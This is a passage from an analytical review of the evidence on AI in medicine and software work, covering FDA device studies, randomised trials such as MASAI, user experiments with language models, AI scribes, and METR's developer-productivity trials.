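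Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's public documents on all 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218, and did not address the question for 180. Only 53 devices (6%) had a study described as prospective, 12 of them randomised. The documents gave no design for 259 of the 505 studies. If those had the same mix of designs as the rest, about 109 devices (12%) would have prospective evidence. The true number is probably lower, because a company with a prospective study has good reason to mention it.

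Other counts differ. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and also finds 53 (8%) with prospective data, six of them with a randomised trial. In the most recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. They call these prospective, but they label four as retrospective in their breakdown, which leaves 30.

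The longer list of devices appears to have less prospective evidence behind it than the shorter one because of how Abulibdeh and colleagues searched. They took trial numbers from links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would easily miss an unregistered study or a trial that began after clearance, and they acknowledge that they may have undercounted. Their figure of three devices tested on patient outcomes, quoted in the opening section, is probably low for the same reason. Still, of the 34 trials they did find, 28 had accuracy or another stand-in measure as their main result, and companies sponsored 32.

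The denominator is also flawed, because each entry on the FDA's list is one authorisation. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on the list on 15 October 2026. A company that updates its product and gets the new version cleared separately adds another entry, so a single well-tested product can appear several times with its trial attached to only one entry.

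European data on radiology software suggest that the counting method matters a lot. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 3 of 1,059 American radiology devices (0.3%) to a registered trial. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched journals for papers on 173 radiology products on sale in Europe in March 2023. About a third of the products (34%) had no peer-reviewed paper, and 31% had at least one on something beyond accuracy, such as whether the product changed radiologists' diagnoses, patients' treatment or costs. This standard is much looser than requiring a registered trial, because a study of radiologists reading stored scans with and without the software would meet it. Companies must also give European certifiers clinical evidence that the public never sees.

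Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked recalls among Windecker's 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study, 7.2% for those whose documents did not say whether there was one, and 2.6% for devices with a study. Hardware may explain much of the gap, since 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. After adjustment for this and other features, devices with no information about a study still had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes the possibility of no difference.

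### Why 2% is not a success rate

A study from outside AI offers an example of a better count. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) identified 101 papers, published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that explicitly promised a new treatment or means of prevention, and traced what had become of each promise by October 2002. Twenty-seven had led to a published randomised trial, 19 to a trial with a positive result, and five to a licensed use. Doctors were widely using only one of those five.

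The 5 in 101 figure and the 2% from intensive care measure different things, although they look similar. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed each idea for about two decades. Berkhout and colleagues graded each paper on what it described when it was published, and they state that they did not follow individual models from one level to the next. If the 101 basic-science papers had been graded this way, all of them would have been near the bottom of the scale, and the rate of reaching use would have been 0%.

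Grading papers can also make a successful field look bad. Suppose researchers build 100 models, validate each one at a second hospital, run a clinical study of each, and publish a separate paper at each step. Only a third of the 300 papers would go beyond validation, even though every model did.

Many papers were probably never meant to lead to a product. Of the 1,215 intensive-care studies that built a model, 562 (46%) used MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records, and another 78 used a similar public database. Anyone can build a model from such data without a hospital that wants it, for instance to compare two algorithms. If none of the 25 clinical papers came from these 640 studies, leaving out the 640 would double the rate to 4%. Most of the early COVID-19 reports did not describe the model's intended use or the patients it was for. China produced 368 of the intensive-care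 papers but only one of the clinical ones, while the US produced 304 and nine. Chinese models are unlikely to be ten times harder to use, so part of the gap may come from different reasons for writing papers.

The models in recent papers have also had little time to reach clinics. The number of development papers in intensive care rose from 184 in 2021 to 274 in 2023, or about 22% a year. If a model typically entered a clinic five years after its first paper (an invented figure), the clinical papers of 2023 would come from the models of 2018, when, at that growth rate, the field published a little over a third as many development papers. Dividing by the 2018 number instead raises the 2% to about 5%.

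Antonissen and colleagues checked 85 European radiology products in both 2020 and 2023, which gives direct evidence that time matters. The share with a peer-reviewed paper rose from 39% to 81%, and the share with a paper on something beyond accuracy rose from 20% to 43%. Another 13 products left the market or the register between the two checks, which inflates the later figures. Even if none of those 13 ever had a paper, about 70% of the original group would have had one by 2023.

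The review misses some systems in use. Epic sells a model that predicts death in intensive care, but the review places no model at level 9 because reviewers can record routine use only when a paper describes it. The review also excludes tools whose scope goes beyond intensive care. Berkhout and colleagues mention one such tool, which analyses nurses' notes and lowered the risk of deterioration in a large randomised trial.

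The same 2% could therefore reflect very different success rates among teams that seriously tried to deploy a model. If 63 of the 1,263 papers came from teams with a hospital, money and a plan to deploy, and those teams wrote all 25 clinical papers, about 40% of serious attempts reached a clinic. If 625 papers came from such teams, the figure is 4%. Nobody has counted the serious attempts, and it is rarely clear from the papers which ones they were.

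Counting the failures that nobody published would lower the rate. Level 8 also records only that someone measured a clinical effect, whatever the result.

Counting systems by the furthest stage they reached would also treat some that were later withdrawn as successes. Caliskan and colleagues describe Tessa, a rule-based chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders that did well in randomised trials. It later went into service with a generative AI feature that should not have been switched on, and had to be taken offline after it gave users harmful dieting advice.

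## Randomised trials of medical AI

Only a few percent of the systems in the stage counts had reached patients, and fewer still had been tested in a randomised trial. These trials are stronger evidence than any so far, because a leaked answer or an easier mix of patients can inflate a benchmark score but should not produce a consistent difference between two groups chosen at random. Seven or eight in ten of the published trials report success, but most measured an intermediate outcome such as polyps found, and only a handful measured whether patients lived longer or had fewer strokes.

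### What the trials measured

The 81% success rate quoted in the opening section comes from 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Han and colleagues included a trial only if the AI had influenced patients' care. In 65 trials the main outcome improved significantly. Another five showed non-inferiority, meaning care with the AI was not worse than the alternative by more than a preset margin. Fifteen found no significant difference, and in the remaining trial an AI system for childhood cataracts did significantly worse than doctors.

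Han and colleagues sort the trials by main outcome:

| Main outcome | Trials | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or accuracy | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Management of care | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Doctors' decisions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Detection has the lowest success rate, which is surprising if intermediate outcomes are easier to improve, but the categories mix intermediate and final outcomes. "Management of care" includes the time patients spend with their blood sugar in the target range, which is an intermediate outcome. "Behaviour and symptoms" combines pain after surgery, a final outcome, with whether people with diabetes followed up a referral, an intermediate one.

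Gastroenterology accounts for 37 of the 86 trials, mostly of software that spots polyps on video. Han and colleagues suggest this is because a doctor who finds a polyp usually removes it and can't repeat the examination, whereas radiologists can read the same scan with and without AI, so a study of accuracy doesn't need randomisation. Four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of the 37 trials. Leaving out gastroenterology would raise the success rate slightly, to 84%, so these trials don't explain why the overall rate is high.

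Newer reviews report somewhat lower rates. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) searched up to April 2026 and found 31 randomised trials in heart and circulatory disease, of which it counted 22 (71%) as positive. In one of the 22, only two of the four main outcomes improved. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covered many fields of medicine up to January 2026 and judged 40 of 54 trials (74%) positive. However, 22 of the 54 tested chatbots and adaptive apps rather than systems that detect or predict disease, and the reviewers considered the trial authors' own interpretation as well as the statistics.

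A review by Yan and colleagues in *European Radiology* (July 2026) covered only AI for reading scans. According to OC Academy's *Is AI in Radiology Truly Effective?* (2026), the review found that AI helped doctors miss less disease and shortened image processing. It also found that many tools raised too many false alarms and that the benefits were smaller in emergency care. Many of the trials had a high risk of bias and relied on stand-in outcomes. All these reviews draw on overlapping sets of trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

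### Breast screening in Sweden

The most informative trial of a detection system is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran within Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and to help them find suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading.

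*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes all the results, which the researchers published in stages. An early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (the plausible range was 9% to 51%).

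In the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for cancers that screening had missed. These interval cancers are found between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Of the trial's measures, they are the closest to a final outcome, because screening is meant to catch such tumours earlier.

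| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The 12% difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so.

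The gain in sensitivity was significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening, so it is not independent evidence that fewer women had a missed cancer. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates in the table amount to roughly 339 screen-detected and 82 interval cancers with AI, against 265 and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

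AI-supported reading found about 74 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Some of the other 63 or so were probably tumours that the next round would have caught anyway, and some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they grew so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Telling the two apart would take longer follow-up. Sánchez notes that none of the analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome, so the effect on both is unknown.

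*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, September 2026) describes results on interval cancers and mortality as still awaited, which may seem to contradict this account. Its literature search ended in December 2025, a month before the *Lancet* published the interval-cancer result. Mortality results are still awaited.

Ciurescu and colleagues also pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies and got a detection ratio of 1.13, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 1.55, which includes no gain. Five non-randomised studies, one of them with 463,094 German women, gave a more precise estimate of 1.22. Ridley (2026), in *Week in Review*, reports that detection rose by 15% under a protocol in Spain while radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, but does not describe the study as randomised. These estimates all point to higher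 detection, but only one randomised trial supports this.

### More polyps, but which ones?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas (benign growths that can become cancerous) they find. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video. Trials usually compare the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

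Software raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopy patients in whom at least one adenoma is found. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it, and another of 1,058 patients in which it was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

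Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Small adenomas seldom turn into cancer, so researchers have looked separately at advanced adenomas, which are larger or have more abnormal cells and are the main target of the examination. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 21 trials in which software found more polyps but not significantly more advanced adenomas. Hall (2025), in *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection*, reports that across 39 trials adenoma detection was 22% higher with AI, but there was still no significant effect on advanced adenomas. The relative gains in adenoma detection in the two trials above were larger, at about 30% and 43%.

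The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a small gain, because advanced adenomas are less common and chance could hide a small effect even in a large set of trials. But there is good reason to expect little gain, because large growths are easier to see and doctors probably find most of them without help.

The colonoscopy trials also show how an intermediate outcome can stop being a good guide once a system improves it directly. The adenoma detection rate is a sensible measure of a doctor's work because a doctor who finds many small adenomas is probably examining the whole bowel carefully, and so finding the dangerous ones too. Software that mainly adds small adenomas raises the rate without necessarily helping doctors find more of the dangerous ones. Each extra finding also means a removal, a laboratory test and perhaps an earlier repeat examination. Of the 32 gastroenterology trials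 that reported procedure times, 12 found that procedures took significantly longer with AI, and two found that they were shorter.

### Trials that measured final outcomes

Only three of the 31 trials in Ong's review had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint as their main outcome, and all three succeeded.

The first took place in Taiwan, with 15,965 hospital patients. An AI system read their electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerted doctors to patients at high risk. The group with alerts had a 17% lower death rate over the next 90 days, with a plausible range from 1% to 30%. That range only just excludes no effect, but death is among the most important outcomes a trial can measure, and knowing which group a patient was in can't bias the count.

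Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found no other randomised trial in general hospital medicine with deaths as its main outcome. They caution that the benefit was concentrated in patients the algorithm rated high-risk. This limits how many people such a system can help, but it makes the result more believable, since an alert can only save patients for whom it goes off.

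The second trial covered 21,603 people in China with an acute ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. Some hospitals used an AI system that analysed patients' brain scans and supported treatment decisions. Their patients had 26% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease over three months. In the third trial, with 357 patients, using AI to guide a procedure for an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation cut the rate of recurrence within a year by 70%. Recurrence is arguably an intermediate outcome, because it measures heart rhythm rather than how patients feel or how long they live.

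Ong and colleagues also pooled three trials, including the Chinese one, that reported major heart and vascular events. These events occurred in 3.2% of patients with AI support and 4.3% of those without. More than nine in ten of the patients came from the Chinese trial, and the pooled result is no longer statistically significant if any one of the three trials is removed. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

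An Australian trial gave people with atrial fibrillation automated phone calls from a conversational AI system and found no clear improvement in their quality of life compared with usual care. The AI group scored about 2 points higher, but the plausible range ran from 8 points lower to 12 points higher. With only 84 participants, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Quality of life should surely count as a final outcome, and including this trial makes the record in this review three successes out of four.

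The largest trial to show no benefit measured an intermediate outcome, new diagnoses of heart failure. It covered 1.55 million patients in Britain, 92% of everyone in Ong's review, and gave doctors AI-enabled stethoscopes and training in their use. The rate of new diagnoses was 6% lower than under usual care, a difference well within the range of chance. Similar tools had increased detection of heart failure or weak heart function in each of three earlier trials. In one of them, with 22,641 patients at American primary care sites, an ECG program raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%.

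These results don't necessarily conflict. The British trial measured diagnoses across the whole patient population, so it tested whether supplying a tool and teaching people to use it changes care, which is closer to what a health service would be buying. A device that detects heart failure well will have little effect on that measure if doctors rarely use it.

The accuracy of sepsis alerts has varied widely between hospitals, but they have some randomised evidence too. Taj and colleagues describe a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a machine-learning flag also notified a pharmacist. Patients with the flag got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the other patients. The trial took place in a single hospital, but it suggests that staff can use the extra time an early alert gives them.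 Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on the model's accuracy.

Three of the four studies in the review that reported fewer deaths were not randomised. The largest compared hospitals in a 19-hospital American system before and after each introduced an alert for patients who were getting worse, and found 16% fewer deaths within 30 days. Another compared patients whose doctors had responded to a sepsis alert with those whose doctors had not. This comparison is particularly hard to interpret because doctors may respond faster to patients who are easier to diagnose or treat.

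### Why 81% overstates the odds

The 81% success rate describes the published trials fairly but is a poor estimate of a new system's chance of success, partly because trials test only the few systems that did well on stored data and that someone thought worth the money. If, hypothetically, one validated model in ten reached a trial and 81% of those trials succeeded, only about 8% of validated models would have a successful trial behind them.

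Unpublished trials are another reason, and they account for the wide range, from 30% to 93%, that the opening section gave for the true success rate. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found 627 registered trials of AI technology but could readily identify only nine as published. Nine must be a large undercount, since Han and colleagues found 86 published trials in their own search. Many of the 627 were also still running. Han and colleagues are still right that nobody knows how many of the unreported trials failed.

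Most of the trials were also small and local. Of the 86, 54 (63%) took place at a single centre, and the median number of patients was 359. A hospital that volunteers to test a system is likely to have keen staff and may have helped to build it, which could make a positive result more likely. In Ong's review, 10 of the 13 single-centre trials (77%) were positive, compared with 12 of the 18 multicentre ones (67%), but with so few trials the difference could easily be luck. Setting may matter more, since three of the four trials in primary care practices found no effect.

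Even a large trial tests one product in one health system. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone and estimated that its AUROC in a new screening programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They found no sign that accuracy was higher in more recent studies. So a Swedish result doesn't guarantee that a different product will work in another country. An older generation of mammography software had already disappointed in ordinary clinics.

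Staff in most of these trials knew which patients had the AI. This matters little for deaths but could considerably affect detection, because a doctor who knows the software is running may look harder or be more willing to call a borderline finding positive. Ong and colleagues rated only seven of their 31 trials as having a low risk of bias.

Finally, effects on intermediate outcomes are easier to show. MASAI illustrates this with a single system and a single group of women. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 46,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming a rise in cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, and MASAI had 53,000. For the same chance of confirming a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, it would have needed nearly 600,000 in each group. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer still over a few years.

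A null result on a final outcome therefore often means the trial was too small, and researchers with a limited budget will choose an outcome they can afford to measure. The three successes on final outcomes in Ong's review are not enough to show whether such outcomes are harder to improve. Of the 28 other trials, 19 succeeded (68%), and at that rate three successes in a row would happen almost a third of the time. Teams that can pay for a trial with 16,000 or 21,000 patients have probably also picked their most promising system.

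### What a gain in detection is worth

Despite this scepticism, a randomised gain in detection is still a real effect. In Sweden, screening found more cancers in the AI group because of how the mammograms were read, and a benchmark flaw cannot explain that. It would be unreasonable to give this gain no value until a mortality trial has results, particularly as such a trial may never happen.

How much credit a gain in detection deserves depends on whether treating the disease earlier is known to help, and whether the extra cases resemble those for which that is known. For breast cancer, the first condition mostly holds. Ciurescu and colleagues cite reviews estimating that mammography screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 20% to 40% among the women invited, though researchers still debate the size of the benefit. There is also some evidence for the second condition. In MASAI, sensitivity rose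 for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and account for much of the concern about overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only. In colonoscopy, the second condition is doubtful because the extra adenomas are mostly small, so a detection gain of the same size deserves much less credit.

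A trial can also establish a benefit that doesn't depend on finding more disease. Radiologists in MASAI did 44% less reading, which counts as a gain as long as the screening is no worse, and the trial was designed to test that. Saved time is the best-supported benefit of AI in breast screening so far, but AI does not consistently save time across medicine. Of the 52 trials in Han's review that measured time, 18 found a significant saving, 13 found that the work took longer and 21 found no clear change. All five radiology trials that measured time found a saving.

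MASAI did not measure whether less reading leads to shorter waits for patients. Britain's own trial of AI in breast screening, EDITH, was about to start recruiting when the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed it in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. The college warned that the technology would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays.

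## Experiments with people using language models

Most of the systems in those trials did one fixed job, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. A language model responds to whatever someone types, so any benefit depends on what the person asks, whether they believe the answer and what they do next. Benchmark scores leave this out because they measure the model working alone. The most useful experiments compare people who have a model with people who don't, and some also test the model by itself.

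### Diagnosis from written cases

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial described in the opening section, in which models named the right condition 95% of the time alone but much less often when members of the public used them. The trial included 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, then listed the conditions it might be and chose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

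A little under half of the answers from people without a chatbot included a relevant condition, compared with about a third of the answers from chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and about 43% of all answers to that question were right. The models alone got 56% on the same question, so the 95% figure applies only to naming conditions, the task they were best at.

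Users often left out information the models needed. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models still suggested a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had little help in choosing among them. The advice could also be inconsistent. When two people sent very similar descriptions of symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

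Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in some cases the models scored above 80% where user accuracy was below 20%. They also replaced the human participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

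One weakness of the trial is that its participants were paid £2.25 each to pretend to be ill. Someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully, though fear could also make them worse at both.

Access to a model did not help doctors much either, although they know which details matter. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Missing information probably doesn't explain why doctors using GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, because the cases were already written out. The doctors may have asked GPT-4 narrow questions, or kept their own view when it had a better one.

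People are sometimes right to keep their own view. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors trained in AI. Beginners may have more to gain from using a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement among students.

### Language models in working clinics

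*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. A tool built on GPT-4o analysed each officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days.

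The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but after adjusting for the clinic and officer each patient saw, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics (one had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other). The plausible range for the adjusted odds ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. A smaller benefit than the trial was designed to detect remains possible, because it was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was an optimistic target.

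The officers' notes did improve. Expert reviewers read 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study by the clinic network and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without a nearly identical tool. Independent doctors rated those visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool.

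*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to distrust ratings by doctors who have not examined the patient. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients and revised each plan after advice from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated each patient, and later rated both plans. For 491 of the patients, the doctor did not know which plan was the revised one. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

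Laboratory results were consistent with the judgement of the doctors who had seen the patients. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did. The health workers did not find significantly more of the patients who had one of the three conditions. A likely reason for the disagreement is that a model can make a plan fit the notes better even when the notes omit the decisive symptom, and someone who reads only the notes can't see what is missing. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

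Developers often rely on trained users to filter out bad advice, but the health workers in these clinics did this poorly. The Nigerian health workers received 3.75 recommendations per patient and followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red signals and rated 92% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified.

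*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 records from an earlier period in Kenyan clinics, identifies harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Clinicians carried 67 of these into the final record. The process also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 visits. In 62% of visits the clinician changed nothing.

The clearest success came from giving the model a narrower task, interviewing patients before they saw a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations then took 3.14 minutes on average,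 compared with 4.41 without the chatbot, a 28.7% reduction. The saving was about 24% after including the time specialists spent reading the reports. Patients who used the chatbot also found communication easier (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), although patients knew which group they were in.

This design avoids two of the problems in Bean's trial because the chatbot asks the questions and a specialist judges the answers. The specialists' notes were indistinguishable between the groups, so the gain was probably in speed and not in better decisions. Participating specialists saw 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues, but that comparison was not randomised, and patients waited about as long as before.

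Other positive reports are harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026) reports better interactions for patients who received plain-language summaries before their visit. Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE on 98 patients at one hospital and presented the result in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) points out that the study had no comparison group. Doctors watching the chats never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up to six. That is encouraging evidence on safety, but it can't show that patients were better off.

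### Note-writing tools

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual methods for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those using their usual methods. Doctors using DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

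The absolute gain was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users cut 41 seconds from each note and the comparison group cut 18 seconds without any AI, a net saving of 23 seconds. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts such results with Microsoft's claim that DAX saves five minutes per visit. Doctors in the comparison group had been spending less than four and a half minutes on an entire note. Microsoft's figure may include other work around the visit, so the two numbers may not be directly comparable.

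Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits (33.5% for DAX and 29.5% for Nabla). If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where doctors used it, it cut writing time in those visits by about 32%. Using it in every visit would probably save less than 32% overall, because doctors presumably chose the visits where it helped most. Doctors in the trial also reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally", so they had to spend time checking every draft. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69%, seven times the best result in the UCLA trial, but it used simulated visits, which miss much of the effect of low use and checking.

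Later studies mostly find that AI scribes save a modest amount of time. AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests* covers a comparison of 1,809 doctors who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled clinic, or about 3% of the working day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* covers a second randomised trial, in which documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (22 minutes) a day and clinicians were less exhausted. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the time savings as low, and its pooled range includes no saving.

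AI scribes may improve doctors' wellbeing more than they save time. Burnout scores in the UCLA trial were about 7% better with either tool, including the one that saved no measurable time. Doctors' impressions are a poor guide to time saved. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed their documentation time had fallen, but this belief was not linked to the measured change.

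### Software development

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

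Lobentanzer sets this beside experiments with Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub:

| Experiment | Who used AI, and for what | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot laboratory trial | Freelancers writing the same small web server | 56% faster |
| Microsoft field experiment | Staff doing their normal work | 12.9–21.8% more pull requests a week |
| Accenture field experiment | Staff doing their normal work | 7.5–8.7% more pull requests a week |
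| METR trial | Experienced developers in their own projects | 19% slower |

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so counting pull requests measures output, not its quality or value. The researchers also warn that the estimates from the two field experiments are imprecise. The first and last rows differ partly because a small, self-contained program is quick to check. In a large project, the developers in METR's trial spent more time reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code than they saved by not writing it. They also had less to gain, because they already knew the projects well. In a field study of 5,172 customer support agents, cited by Lobentanzer, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, and most of the gain went to less experienced and lower-skilled workers.

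METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) called its results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Developers who expect the largest gains are the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. In its February 2026 progress report, METR adds that some developers kept tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and that many now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time taken per task hard to interpret. METR thinks the newer models do speed developers up materially. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the developers' reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence by itself, given how wrong developers in the first trial were about their own speed.

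METR also tested whether code that passes a benchmark is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified gives models real programming problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. Four developers who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions (The Decoder). They would have rejected about half of the ones that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions (METR, 2026). At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce acceptable code for about 30% of the problems.

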